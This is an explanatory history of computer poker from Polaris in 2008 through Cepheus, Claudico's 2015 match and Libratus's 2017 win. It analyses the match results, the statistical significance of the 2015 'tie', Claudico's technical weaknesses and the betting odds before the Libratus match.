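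Polaris prepared for the July 2008 rematch by playing eight billion hands against itself, according to the University of Alberta's *Artificial intelligence takes home the pot at the poker table* (2008). Its programmers also improved its ability to identify an opponent's style and switch to a strategy to counter it. It faced seven players associated with Stoxpoker, a coaching website. Two matches were played remotely, followed by four in Las Vegas. All six were limit matches with duplicate cards and 500 hands per player. The stakes were nominally a hundred times higher, so a lead of less than $25,000 counted as a draw. The scores are from the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition*.

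| Match | Players | Humans' combined score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote 1 | Hawrilenko, Palansky | +$25,500 | Humans win |
| Remote 2 | Grudzien, Hendon | −$120,000 | Polaris wins |
| Live 1 | Grudzien, Hendon | −$5,000 | Draw |
| Live 2 | McRoberts, Acosta | +$50,000 | Humans win |
| Live 3 | Newhouse, Palansky | −$56,000 | Polaris wins |
| Live 4 | Hawrilenko, Palansky | −$89,500 | Polaris wins |

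Polaris won three matches, lost two and drew one. In the third live match, Mark Newhouse won $251,500, more than anyone else in the event. IJay Palansky was dealt the same bad hands that Polaris held against Newhouse, and he lost $307,500. The humans lost that match because Palansky lost more with those hands than Polaris did.

Over all six matches, Polaris finished $195,000 ahead, or about 33 mbb/game over 6,000 hands. Without duplicate dealing, the margin of error would be about 130 mbb/game, so duplicate dealing would have had to cut it by three-quarters to make the lead significant. The two matches together show that Polaris was close to good professionals at limit, but not that it had passed them.

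Michael Bowling, who led the Alberta group, called the 2008 result a "crossing point", according to an article reproduced by the University of Alberta. In another, he expected several rematches "over the next year or so" before everyone accepted that machines had surpassed humans at poker (University of Alberta). This was optimistic, since two years later the poker press was still waiting for the next public match. Bowling also cautioned that Polaris had played "the simplest form of poker", and that games without betting limits or with more than two players were still to come. Matt Hawrilenko, who had lost the last match, was already worried about his income. He said programs could certainly beat some of his opponents, whether or not they could beat him.

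### What "essentially solved" means

Bowling and his colleagues announced their solution of heads-up limit in January 2015, seven and a half years after Laak made his "next few years" prediction.

A program can beat every professional without having solved the game, because it may have weaknesses that none of them has found. Researchers call a game "ultra-weakly solved" when they know what result each side can guarantee itself from the start, and "weakly solved" when they also have a strategy that secures that result. Weakly solving heads-up poker therefore means computing a Nash equilibrium. Cepheus fell very slightly short, with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game, which means a perfect opponent would win about one big blind from it every 1,000 hands. "Essentially solved" means that this shortfall is too small for anyone to detect by playing.

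Bowling and colleagues derived their threshold of 1 mbb/game from a 70-year lifetime of play, which comes to about 61 million hands. With limit's standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, the standard error of the average after that many hands is

5 ÷ √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 mbb/game.

The team used a one-in-twenty chance that a perfect opponent finishes behind, which corresponds to a result 1.64 standard errors below expectation. With a standard error of 0.64 mbb/game, that is about 1.05 mbb/game, which the team rounded to 1.

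The 2008 version of Polaris, which played the matches in Las Vegas, was exploitable for 235 mbb/game. By the same calculation, someone who knew its strategy perfectly would have needed only about 1,200 hands, or six hours at 200 hands an hour, to reach the same level of confidence.

Most of the engineering went into reducing memory use. Storing the strategy and the regret totals uncompressed would have taken 262 terabytes. The team compressed them to under 11 terabytes and divided the game into 110,565 parts, so that its computers could load, update and save one part at a time. The researchers then checked the strategy by computing the best possible reply to it across the whole game, which a 2011 technique had made practical for limit hold'em.

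### Whether progress at limit carried over

Polaris and Cepheus were strong evidence about limit poker, but no-limit is so much larger that success at one need not lead to success at the other. One poker player raised this objection in a 2008 comment on the blog Overcoming Bias. The commenter could imagine machines mastering limit, but thought they would not master no-limit "extremely soon" and that it might even be "AI-Complete", meaning as hard as building a machine with human-level intelligence. The commenter saw no-limit as less a matter of mathematics than of predicting opponents better than they predict you. Libratus won eight and a half years later without modelling its opponents, so the commenter was closer on the timing than on the reason for it.

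The argument from the game's size was stronger. In May 2015, Science News' *Computer program rivals top poker players in complex card game* reported that programs were practically unbeatable at limit, but that the many possible betting combinations made no-limit much more complicated. Researchers had solved a game with 3.94 million decision points in 2005 and one with 13.8 trillion by January 2015, so the size of solved games had grown about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would have taken another half-century to solve the smaller no-limit game used in the 2009 program competition, which had 10^48 decision points, and more than two centuries to solve the research format Claudico and Libratus played.

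Anyone who expected a no-limit win within a few years was relying on approximation. Programs played no-limit using abstraction, which shrinks the game by treating similar hands alike and allowing only a few bet sizes. They then used the solution to the smaller game to guide their play in the full one. No one knew how much this weakened them against good players.

The best evidence that approximation was working came from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. It began in 2006 with five teams and one game, heads-up limit (Littman and Zinkevich, *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*). The University of Alberta had little time to prepare, so it entered older programs and won, Neil Burch said in the university's *Poker Chips versus Silicon Chips*. By 2008 the field had grown to 19 programs from six countries (*2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary*). By 2010 the competition included heads-up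 no-limit, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartanian4 came first in one of that game's two divisions (University of Alberta, 2010).

A later version, Tartanian7, beat every other entrant in the no-limit game by a statistically significant margin. Its developers used it as the basis for a new program, Claudico. In *Claudico*, Brown and Sandholm (2015) could reasonably call the program the strongest no-limit poker AI in the world.

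Programs were improving, but competitions among them only ranked them against each other and could not show how far ahead the best professionals were. The rankings also depended on the scoring. At limit in 2010, one division ranked programs by their total winnings and the other eliminated the weakest in stages. The two divisions had different winners, and Alberta's entries came second in one and third in the other.

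Bowling and colleagues also found that the top entrants among old limit programs had beaten each other by tiny margins but differed greatly in exploitability. Alberta's 2009 program lost less to Cepheus than its 2008 program did, yet its exploitability was higher, at 441 mbb/game compared with 267. Its developers had solved a more detailed version of the game in separate fragments, and combining them left weaknesses that a professional might have found but other programs never tested. Even 100,000 hands without duplicate dealing would leave a margin of error of 31 mbb/game, which is wider than Cepheus's lead over any of the programs from 2007 onward. The full no-limit game was too large for the exploitability check used on the limit programs.

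Only matches could show how programs compared with human players, and few were played at no-limit. Card Player's *Poker Computer Can Compete as "Low-Level Professional"* reports that Bowling told The Economist his program could play heads-up no-limit at "a low-level professional level". The Economist article was probably the one from July 2010 listed in the University of Alberta's *Press*. Bowling had been working out of public view, so outsiders had no match by which to judge the claim.

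Tuomas Sandholm, who led the Claudico team, said in a statement carried by Bioscience Technology (2015) that the team knew from the competitions that Claudico was the strongest program but had "no idea" how it would do against four of the top ten human players. Claudico finished behind them, though Spice and Watts reported the result as a statistical tie.

### Sandholm's forecast of one to five years

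Later that month, Sandholm made the most specific forecast of the period, saying in Live Science's *How an Artificial Intelligence Learned to 'Bluff' at Poker* that he was "guessing" that a poker program would be "stronger than the best humans in the world in one to five years". The article places the Claudico match "earlier this month", so the forecast dates from May 2015 and covers May 2016 to May 2020.

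Libratus beat four heads-up specialists 20 months later, near the early end of the window. Sandholm did not say which form of poker he meant or what would count as proof, whereas a survey of AI researchers the year after his forecast used a specific event, the World Series of Poker. The context suggests he meant heads-up no-limit, but the forecast also holds for multiplayer poker, because Pluribus won at six-player tables in 2019.

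Sandholm had obvious reasons to sound hopeful, since he was responsible for the program that had just finished behind. He also had better information than almost anyone else, because for the first time he had results from 80,000 hands against top professionals instead of rankings against other programs. He gave a wide time range for his prediction and warned that it would take many more hands to establish that a program was truly better.

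He later described his expectations very differently. Just after Libratus won, he told Eadicicco (2017), in *This Researcher Programmed the Perfect Poker-Playing Computer*, that when he began studying poker 12 years earlier he had never imagined a computer beating the best players, "at least not in my lifetime". He may well have remembered 2005 accurately, but by July 2007 he was telling Markoff about rapid progress in the algorithms, and by May 2015 he expected the win within five years.

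## The 2015 Claudico match and the dispute over its result

Claudico began its match against four professionals on 24 April 2015. Its developer, Tuomas Sandholm, told Walters and Watts (2015) for the university's announcement, *Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence*, "I think it's a 50-50 proposition," and added that there was a good chance of losing. Doug Polk, widely considered the best heads-up no-limit player in the world, imagined that the humans had an edge, but he put little weight on his guess because he did not know what he would be up against.

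In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Who's got the upper hand?*, published that morning, Polk said he knew computers would eventually win but hoped to make them "go a few more rounds" first, as Garry Kasparov had. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it a year later.

A week later, with the humans ahead at the halfway point, the university described the players as much surer of themselves. In *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"*, Walters and Watts (2015) wrote that the professionals had been "confident that they would crush Claudico". They quoted no player saying so, and the claim made a modest human lead look like a good result for the program. Polk's milder words from before the match are better evidence. Near the end of the match, Jason Les, another of the four, similarly told the Los Angeles Times (*Artificial intelligence bot vs. the poker pros*,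 2015) that the players had "at least wanted a first-round victory" and knew machines would eventually crush them.

Neither the university's releases nor the press reports quoted a bookmaker's odds, so Sandholm's estimate of an even chance is the closest available figure to betting odds on the match. A press release for the television programme Poker Night in America, also titled *Brains vs. Artificial Intelligence* (2015), made a stronger claim than Sandholm did, describing Claudico as his "perfect poker player".

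### Format, prizes and scores

Polk, Les, Dong Kim and Bjorn Li each played 20,000 hands against Claudico, 80,000 in all, at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh. They used the research format, with blinds of $50 and $100 in play money. Play lasted 13 days, usually from 11 a.m. to 10 p.m., and ended on 7 May. The organisers announced the result the next day. All four players were arguably among the ten best at this form of poker, though the rankings were informal. Polk had tweeted one in February that put himself first, Kim second and Li third.

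For duplicate dealing, the organisers paired Polk with Les and Kim with Li, and seated the two members of each pair in different rooms.

Both sides changed their play during the match. The professionals had already seen Tartanian7, Claudico's predecessor, play some hands, and on many nights they stayed up for hours studying the day's hands for weaknesses in Claudico's play. Claudico kept no record of how its opponents played, but a supercomputer kept refining its general strategy throughout the match. The final score therefore averages results from two weeks of changing play.

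The casino and Microsoft Research put up $100,000 in prize money. Sam Ganzfried, who built Claudico with Sandholm and Noam Brown, explains how it was divided in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015). Each player received $10,000, and the top three shared the remaining $60,000 in proportion to how far each finished ahead of the lowest scorer. The players were therefore competing with one another for the money, and they earned nothing extra for beating Claudico as a team. Card Player's *Poker Pros Extend Lead In Match Against Claudico* wrongly reported that each would collect $100,000 if the team won.

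The prizes below follow from the formula.

| Player | Chips won from Claudico | Win rate (mbb/game) | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorn Li | +$529,033 | +265 | $44,676 |
| Doug Polk | +$213,671 | +107 | $26,735 |
| Dong Kim | +$70,491 | +35 | $18,589 |
| Jason Les | −$80,482 | −40 | $10,000 |
| Team | +$732,713 | +92 | $100,000 |

The team's rate comes from dividing $732,713 by 80,000 hands, which gives $9.16 a hand, or about 0.092 of a $100 big blind.

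Most of the lead came from Kim and Li, who together won $599,524, or 150 mbb/game. The other pair, Polk and Les, won $133,189, or 33 mbb/game. Kim and Li both finished ahead even though each played the hands Claudico held against the other, so good cards alone cannot explain their combined score. Polk's individual win and Les's loss are less informative about either man, since a deal that favoured one worked against the other.

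Individual scores also swung widely. Crowe (2015), in *Humans Cruise to $732,713 Win Over Poker AI*, reported that Polk was $400,368 ahead after the first week and lost almost half of it in the second, after Claudico changed its strategy. Luck could easily account for the drop of about $187,000, because one standard error over 10,000 hands is at least $130,000.

### The argument over a "statistical tie"

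Carnegie Mellon called the result a statistical tie, and Sandholm said that a tie against such players was "a tremendous achievement". The poker press disagreed. Card Player ran the headline *Poker Pros Still Crushing Top Poker Bot Going Into Last Day* before the last day's play and *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot* afterwards. Polk said "Humans won!" in CBS News' *World's Top Poker Players Prevail Over CMU's Computer*. WESA, Pittsburgh's public radio station, took the university's side in *First-Ever Computer Versus Human Poker Competition Ends in Statistical Tie* (2015).

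Sandholm defended the phrase partly by pointing out that the humans' lead was less than half of 1 percent of the $170 million bet during the match. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer fails to beat humans in Carnegie Mellon poker faceoff* gave this as the reason the loss was insignificant. But that percentage doesn't show whether a result is statistically significant. If the match had lasted ten times as long at the same rates, the humans would have led by $7.3 million out of $1.7 billion. The lead would still be 0.43 percent of the money bet, but it would be very unlikely to result from luck over 800,000 hands.

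A significance test estimates how often luck alone would put one side at least this far ahead if the two sides were equally good. Researchers call a result significant at the 95 percent level if that would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Ganzfried reports that the humans' lead was significant at the 90 percent level but not at the 95 percent level, which means that a lead at least this large would occur between 5 and 10 percent of the time between equally good sides.

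He does not give the standard error, but these two levels limit what it could be. If he used the usual two-sided test, the humans' lead of 92 mbb/game was between 1.645 and 1.96 standard errors, which puts one standard error between 47 and 56 mbb/game. If it was about 50, the 95 percent margin is 98 mbb/game either way, so the result is compatible with a true difference ranging from a 6 mbb/game advantage for Claudico to a 190 mbb/game advantage for the humans.

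"Not significant" means only that this range includes zero. The range also includes human advantages several times the 50 mbb/game that professionals consider sizable. The result would be as likely with a true human advantage of 184 mbb/game as with no advantage, because the observed 92 lies halfway between the two. It would be about five times as likely with a true advantage of 92 as with none.

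Showing that the sides were roughly equal would have required a different result and a longer match. If "roughly equal" means within 50 mbb/game, the whole range would have to fall between −50 and +50, which is impossible with a margin of error of 98. Even a tie after 80,000 hands would not have shown that the humans and Claudico were roughly equal.

The match was also unlikely to detect a real difference. If the humans' true advantage had been 50 mbb/game, the match would have had only about a one in six chance of producing a significant result. At 92 mbb/game, the chance would still have been slightly below one in two. Walters and Watts had written that the design would ensure a scientifically significant outcome, but 80,000 hands could do so only if one side was much stronger. The organisers raised the number to 120,000 for the 2017 Libratus match.

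Polk conceded that he was no scientist, but he doubted that the university would have said "Oh, it's a tie" if the program had been ahead. "I'd say the humans have the edge," he tweeted. The Los Angeles Times noted that the humans had finished ahead on nine of 13 full days. That is weak evidence of an edge, because a fair coin comes up heads at least nine times in 13 about 13 percent of the time.

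Poker players normally settle a challenge by agreeing on a number of hands and seeing who is ahead at the end. The professionals beat Claudico by that standard. Kim had beaten another specialist, Nick Frame, in February 2015 by 139 mbb/game over 15,000 hands. Without duplicate dealing, the margin of error over that many hands is at least 200 mbb/game, so Kim's win was less statistically certain than the humans' win over Claudico, but Ganzfried still lists it as a win. The university considered instead whether the professionals would keep winning if play continued indefinitely. The evidence suggested they would, but did not meet the usual standard of proof.

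Several researchers described the result less favourably for Claudico than the university did. Ganzfried, one of its developers, called it "a relatively decisive win for the humans". Moravčík and colleagues wrote that Claudico had lost and quoted a description of the score as a "huge margin of victory". Burch and colleagues judged the result to be on the edge of statistical significance and used it to show why poker needed AIVAT, which they introduced in 2016. In a summary later in 2015, Brown and Sandholm claimed only that Claudico was the first no-limit program to play "at a competitive level" with the best humans.

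### Folding because of the wrong pot size

The professionals' chances of winning the next match depended on why they had won this one, particularly on whether the programmers could correct Claudico's faults. Ganzfried listed those faults in an account published in October 2015, 15 months before Libratus played, so the result of the next match could not have influenced his list.

Claudico relied on an abstraction, a smaller version of the game with only a few bet sizes, which ranged from a tenth of the pot in some situations to all-in. Its developers used 961 processor cores to run CFR on this smaller game for several months. The resulting blueprint, a coarse strategy for the whole game, took up about two terabytes.

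A human opponent could bet any amount, including amounts missing from the blueprint. Claudico then treated the bet as one of the two nearest sizes it had, choosing between them at random. If the actual bet is *x* and the nearest sizes are *A* below and *B* above, all measured as fractions of the pot, the probability of treating the bet as *A* is

(*B* − *x*)(1 + *A*) ÷ [(*B* − *A*)(1 + *x*)].

In Ganzfried's example, a player bets 100 into a pot of 500, so *x* is 0.2. The nearest sizes are a check, which counts as 0, and a quarter of the pot, 0.25. The formula gives 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or one-sixth. Claudico would therefore treat the bet as a check one time in six and as a bet of 125 the rest of the time.

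After that, the blueprint was using the wrong pot size, and the error could grow with each further bet. In one hand Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit, put in close to 10,000 of its 20,000 chips before the flop, and then folded. Its opponent held a pair of nines. Ganzfried says calling would have been profitable with a 25 percent chance of winning, which fits a call of 10,000 into a pot of 30,000. Claudico's actual chance against the nines was about 33 percent. But it had treated the human's raise as a smaller one, so its strategy assumed it had put in only about 7,000. Calling an all-in bet from there would have meant putting in 13,000 to win 27,000, which requires a 32.5 percent chance and makes the fold look far more reasonable.

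A second hand went wrong in much the same way. Claudico held the king of diamonds and a ten. By the turn it had the best pair available from the shared cards and needed one more diamond for a flush. It had committed about three-quarters of its stack when the human went all in, so it needed to win only about one time in eight for a call to be profitable. It folded, although the human held only the ace of diamonds and a two. On the flop, the human had raised by slightly less than the smallest raise in Claudico's abstraction. The formula gave Claudico about a 3 percent chance of treating that raise as a call, and this time it did.

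After the match, Polk reviewed the logs of both hands with Ganzfried and agreed that each fold would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico's strategy assumed. Such blunders were rare, but an opponent who understood the flaw could choose bet sizes to provoke them. Polk seems to have considered this flaw Claudico's biggest weakness.

Researchers call this the off-tree problem, because the opponent's bet leaves the tree of situations that the program has solved. Adding more bet sizes narrows the gaps between them, but some gaps always remain because the abstraction must stay small enough to solve. Some versions of the University of Alberta's program instead made an extra bet to bring the pot back to a size in the abstraction, even though that bet could be a bad one.

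### Last-round play and oversized bluffs

On the river, Claudico stopped using its blueprint and computed a finer strategy for the rest of the hand. Its developers called this form of subgame solving "endgame solving". It used the true pot size, so earlier errors no longer distorted Claudico's betting on that round. However, it estimated which cards each player might hold by assuming that both had followed the blueprint up to that point. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) classes this method as "unsafe", meaning that the new strategy can be easier to exploit than the one it replaces.

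Ganzfried illustrates the danger with rock-paper-scissors. Suppose Ann moves first and Ben replies without seeing her choice. If a program calculates Ben's reply on the assumption that Ann picks each option a third of the time, every reply scores zero on average. The program could then give "always play rock" as Ben's solution, and Ann could beat it by switching to paper.

In practice the method worked well. Polk told Ganzfried that he thought river play was the strongest part of Claudico's game. Burch and two colleagues had published a safer method in 2014, but they told Ganzfried that it performed worse than his.

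Polk objected to some of Claudico's largest river bluffs. It once bet about 19,000 into a pot of about 1,700 with a very weak hand. The shared cards included three spades, and Claudico held none. Polk told Spice and Watts that no human player would risk $19,000 for a pot of $700.

An enormous bet can nevertheless be correct. In the earlier example where Ann holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, she does best by betting all her chips, however small the pot, as long as she bluffs in the right proportion. Her unbeatable hands earn more as the bet grows, even though Ben calls less often. Libratus later bet up to twenty times the pot in a match it won.

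Claudico chose the wrong hands to bluff with. A bluff of 19,000 into a pot of 1,700 breaks even only if the opponent folds 92 percent of the time. The opponent will call with a few very strong hands, so the bluff's success depends heavily on whether the bluffer's own cards make those hands less likely, an effect players call card removal.

Suppose the shared cards are the jack, ten and four of spades, the king of clubs and the queen of hearts. If Claudico holds the three and two of clubs, ten spades remain unseen, and the opponent could hold two of them in 45 ways. If it holds the three of spades and the two of clubs, nine remain, and the opponent could hold two of them in only 36 ways. Both hands are nearly worthless when the players show their cards, but the one with a spade is a much better bluff because it removes a fifth of the possible flushes. Claudico's endgame solver treated the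 two hands alike because it grouped hands mainly by their chance of winning.

The developers noticed the problem during the match and removed the largest bets from the endgame solver. They may have given up an advantage by doing so, because Kim told Ganzfried afterwards that, by the players' own analysis, Claudico had been profiting from those bets. Ganzfried gives no figures, and a profit over part of a match could be luck, but the odd bet sizes were not clearly a weakness.

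### Limping

"Claudico" is Latin for "I limp". In poker, limping means entering the betting by calling the big blind instead of raising. Ganzfried quotes the poker author Phil Gordon's advice that "Limping is for Losers." Claudico limped with close to 10 percent of its hands, and the professionals' analysis suggested that it made money on those hands overall.

This does not settle the argument, because some of those hands might have earned even more with a raise, and the match offers no way to compare. Cepheus, the near-perfect limit program, almost never limps as dealer, but the best way to open may differ when players can choose their bet size. The match gave Claudico's developers little reason to stop it from limping.

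### What the developers could repair

Ganzfried named the off-tree problem and card removal as the two most important subjects for further work. He suggested extending real-time computation to the rounds before the river, which would let a program use the true pot size sooner. Handling card removal required a better way of grouping hands. Both were problems of algorithms and computing power that a program could overcome without understanding people. Libratus later addressed the off-tree problem by solving subgames earlier in the hand and recomputing its strategy for the bets opponents actually made.

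More computing time for the old design would probably not have been enough. Moravčík and colleagues cite tests of four other programs that relied on abstraction, in which a specially designed opponent won more than 3,000 mbb/game from each, four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Claudico may have been harder to exploit because it recomputed its river play, but weaknesses of that size would have given professionals plenty to exploit in a longer match.

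Les thought the progress from Tartanian7 to Claudico in eight months was "huge", and Spice and Watts inferred from this that the program might need only another year to become clearly better than the professionals. Alberta's Michael Bowling predicted that a computer would beat the top players in one to three years. "Up to this point, we just didn't know how close we were," he told reporters. Sandholm predicted that month that it would take one to five years. Libratus won the next match 20 months later, so Polk did not get his few more rounds, and the inference from Les's remark was too optimistic. Bowling's and Sandholm's predictions were both correct.

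## Betting odds and professionals' confidence before the 2017 Libratus match

Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown returned to the Rivers Casino on 11 January 2017 with Libratus, a program they had written from scratch. Two of its four opponents, Jason Les and Dong Kim, had played Claudico in 2015. Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou were new. This time betting sites offered odds on the match and made Libratus a clear underdog.

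### What the odds meant

On the day play began, *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"* (Spice, 2017) reported that international betting sites were quoting odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against Libratus. The implied probability is the chance of winning at which a bet breaks even, which is 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20 percent, at 4-to-1 and 1 ÷ (5 + 1), or about 17 percent, at 5-to-1.

The bookmakers' own estimates were probably a little lower because their odds included a margin. Suppose a site offered 4-to-1 against Libratus, which implies a 20 percent chance, and required a $600 bet on the humans to win $100, which implies 600 ÷ 700, or 86 percent. These add up to 106 percent, and the extra 6 points are the bookmaker's margin. Scaling both down so that they total 100 percent gives Libratus a 19 percent chance. The same margin would reduce the 17 percent implied by 5-to-1 odds to about 16 percent.

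Most published mentions of the odds trace back to Sandholm. Spice and Card Player's *Card-Playing Machine Takes Early Lead In Historic Match Against Poker Pros* both attributed the figures to him. In Pittsburgh Magazine's *Inside the Ultimate Man vs. Machine Poker Match in Pittsburgh*, he said betting sites had favoured the humans by at least 4 to 1. In Aupperlee's *Rematch of brains vs. poker bots under way at Rivers Casino* (2017), he said only that Libratus was an underdog on some sites. Long odds suited Sandholm because they would make a win more impressive and a loss less embarrassing, but he reported them before he knew the result.

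None of these articles names a bookmaker, gives the amounts staked, or follows the odds through the match. IBTimes UK's *Is man or machine better at poker?* contrasted the "early betting odds" with a Libratus lead of $159,288 after 23,340 hands, but gave no later odds. The quoted odds could therefore have reflected only a few small bets, and it is unclear how quickly bettors changed their minds. Les had no side bets on the match, according to Card Player's *Poker Bot Doubles Lead In Historic Match Against Top Human Players*.

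The articles also do not make clear what counted as a win. Card Player reported that either side would win "with statistical significance" by finishing at least one standard deviation above break-even. If the two sides were equally good, each would finish that far ahead about 16 percent of the time, and most matches would have no winner. By that test, odds of 5-to-1 against Libratus would have been close to fair for an even match.

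Darrow (2017, *In Latest Man Vs. Machine Battle, the Machine is Winning*) wrote that odds makers favoured the humans by 4 or 5 to 1. Betting sites more likely settled bets by counting chips than by applying the stricter test. If they did, bettors thought the humans were considerably stronger. Under the stricter test, too, an even match would not have made the humans favourites.

### What the players and developers expected

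Les was more cautious than the bettors. *Top poker pros face off vs. artificial intelligence* (Spice and Allen, 2017), Carnegie Mellon's preview of the match, quoted him as assuming that Libratus would be even more challenging than Claudico, which he had found tough. He thought the outcome was hard to predict because the professionals had improved too. "I don't know what to expect," he told Spice as play began. He compared Libratus to someone who had practised in Antarctica for years and was only now starting to play other people.

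The university's two articles don't quote the other three players, Kim, McAulay and Chou, or indicate what they expected. Les also told Aupperlee, "It means something to me to know that a computer cannot defeat us." This was more a hope than a prediction, and in the same interview he said a loss would not be a bad thing, because the research could help people.

Doug Polk, who had played Claudico but was not in the rematch, made a firmer forecast. After watching the early hands online, he thought Libratus was using many of Claudico's strategies. He told Aupperlee that the developers would have had to improve their program substantially to beat the humans, and that such a large improvement was "just not that likely". He gave no number, but his forecast has a known date and came from one of the best players in the world. His reasoning was weak, because a few early hands could show only a small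 part of what the developers had changed.

But the casino's general manager, Craig Clark, said in the university's preview that "the odds may favor the computer", citing the reputation of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school. Clark was promoting an event at his own casino and had no special knowledge of the program.

Ten days into the match, when Libratus led by $459,154 after 49,240 hands, Chou said that he and his colleagues had initially underestimated it (Spice and Allen, 2017, *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*). "The first couple of days, we had high hopes," he said. Chou already knew that his team was losing, but he was recalling the previous week and had little reason to flatter the program. Around halfway through the match, Kim told Wired, "I didn't realize how good it was until today" (quoted in Nautilus' *Computers Beat Humans at Poker*).

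After the match, McAulay said Libratus had been tougher than he expected, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Les told a press conference the next day, "I showed up thinking there was a good chance we would lose," but added that he had expected a much closer match (Card Player's *Poker Bot Crushes Humans In Historic Match*). His recollection that he might lose fits his uncertainty before play began. In *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* (2017), he also recalled that the team was "feeling really confident" after six days, when it had almost drawn level.

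Sandholm said after the match that he "wasn't confident at all", which may be accurate but also makes the win look more remarkable. He had put Claudico's chances at 50-50 before it played, but neither of the university's articles from the start of the rematch quotes a comparable estimate from him for Libratus. He told Aupperlee that he played Libratus himself the night before the match and "got destroyed", though this proved little because he is not a strong player. By 21 January he was feeling good about its chances, according to Spice and Allen.

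### The case for betting on the humans

The 2015 result was the most direct evidence bettors had. The professionals had beaten Claudico by 92 mbb/game, so its successor had to improve by that much in 20 months just to tie. The new human team also looked strong. Phil Galfond, a successful professional who ran a poker training site, said in the university's preview that each of the four would beat him "decisively".

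Les said poker had become much tougher in the 20 months since Claudico because professionals were studying with game-theory software. Business Insider's *Poker players are getting much better thanks to AI* named two of these programs, PioSOLVER and PokerSnowie. So a version of Libratus that could have beaten the 2015 team might still have lost to the 2017 team.

Bettors also knew little about how Libratus worked. The preview mentioned a faster way of computing an equilibrium and a new method for the end of a hand, but gave too little detail to show how much either would help. Brown posted an academic paper on the theory behind the program only on the last day of play, according to Card Player, and Sandholm withheld the remaining details until the match ended.

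The researchers' own forecasts gave some support to the odds. In May 2015 Sandholm had guessed that a program would surpass the best humans in one to five years. That range covers 48 months, 8 of which had passed by January 2017. If every month was equally likely, there was a 17 percent chance that a program could already beat the best humans, equivalent to odds of 5-to-1 against. Michael Bowling's range of one to three years gives 8 months out of 24, or 33 percent. Neither man meant his range to be used so precisely, but an observer who trusted either of them could reasonably have made Libratus the underdog.

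### What an informed bettor could have known

Claudico's faults were public, and its developers could fix many of them. In October 2015, Sam Ganzfried had described its mistakes about the pot size and its poor choice of bluffs. The Los Angeles Times had also reported that it bet little on hands on which a professional might have bet more. The preview of the 2017 match said that the players had exploited some of Claudico's "all-too-obvious bluffs" and that Libratus would use a new algorithm for the end of a hand.

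The increase in computing power was also public. Sandholm said the team had used about 15 million core hours to build Libratus, at least five times the 2 to 3 million used for Claudico (a core hour is one processor core running for an hour). Claudico had run on a single computer that Sandholm brought to the casino, while Libratus used about half of the Bridges supercomputer during its match (Aupperlee). Libratus's total had reached about 25 million core hours by the end of the match, including computation during play and overnight, according to Communications of the ACM.

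Sandholm and Brown's programs had kept beating other programs. In February 2016, their earlier program Baby Tartanian8 won both heads-up no-limit categories of the Annual Computer Poker Competition. But Claudico had also been developed from a competition winner, and it still lost to human players.

The evidence from published research was mixed. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm's later account of Libratus, cites papers from 2014 and 2016 that addressed a known weakness of Claudico's method by proposing safer ways to recompute a strategy during a hand. But developers had avoided these techniques because they did worse in actual play, and Brown and Sandholm had not yet published the improvements that changed this. A bettor who had read all the literature might have concluded that the problem was still unsolved.

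The last and best clue came in early January 2017, when the Alberta group released a paper reporting that its program DeepStack had beaten professionals at heads-up no-limit, as described in Financial Advisor's *A Computer Just Beat Poker Pros, Achieving a Major AI Milestone*. Those professionals did not specialise in the heads-up game, and Libratus came from a different team. Still, the paper was direct evidence that no-limit was within reach, and anyone who backed the humans mainly because no program had beaten professionals at it should have reconsidered.

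Adam Kucharski, who wrote a book on the science of betting, told Financial Advisor, "There was the idea that this game would be safer for much longer". He was speaking after the fact and did not say whose idea it was.

These facts together justified shorter odds than 4-to-1, but did not clearly make Libratus the favourite, because outsiders had no results for it against strong human players.

### How the match was run

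Each professional played 30,000 hands in the research format. The players and Sandholm had agreed to raise the total from 80,000 hands to 120,000 so that luck was less likely to leave the result in doubt. Each man played two tables at once to fit the hands into 20 days.

The organisers again used duplicate dealing and seated the two members of each pair in different rooms. For the statistics, they added the results of each pair of mirrored hands and treated the sum as one observation.

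The professionals could share strategies, and every night they studied the day's hands, which the university gave them. But they had to play without the on-screen statistics they normally used online. McAulay said in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros* that without them he could not tell whether Libratus had really started folding less, and that the uncertainty cost the team "a lot of money".

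According to Brown and Sandholm, each of the four players was guaranteed $20,000 from the $200,000 prize fund. They split the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each did than the worst performer among them. As in 2015, the players earned nothing extra for a team victory, although *Card Player* wrongly reported that each man would win $50,000 if the team beat the machine.

### The result

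Libratus won by $1,766,250 when play ended on 30 January. Each player's chip total in the table comes from Card Player, and the prizes are calculated with the formula.

| Player | Chips against Libratus | Win rate (mbb/game) | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong Kim | −$85,649 | −29 | $74,348 |
| Daniel McAulay | −$277,657 | −93 | $61,213 |
| Jimmy Chou | −$522,857 | −174 | $44,439 |
| Jason Les | −$880,097 | −293 | $20,000 |
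| Team | −$1,766,250 | −147 | $200,000 |

The individual losses add up to $10 more than the official total, presumably because of a small error in one of the figures.

The match was close for almost a week. Libratus led by $75,000 after the first day, but luck could easily produce such a lead over only 2,800 hands. By the end of the sixth day, the humans had cut the lead to less than $50,000. That night they decided to re-raise before the flop with every hand they played, because they believed a particular re-raise size would work well against the program. "We applied this crazy strategy we would never do online," Kim recalled in *How an AI took down four world-class poker pros*. They lost heavily the next day, though Kim and Les also blamed bad luck.

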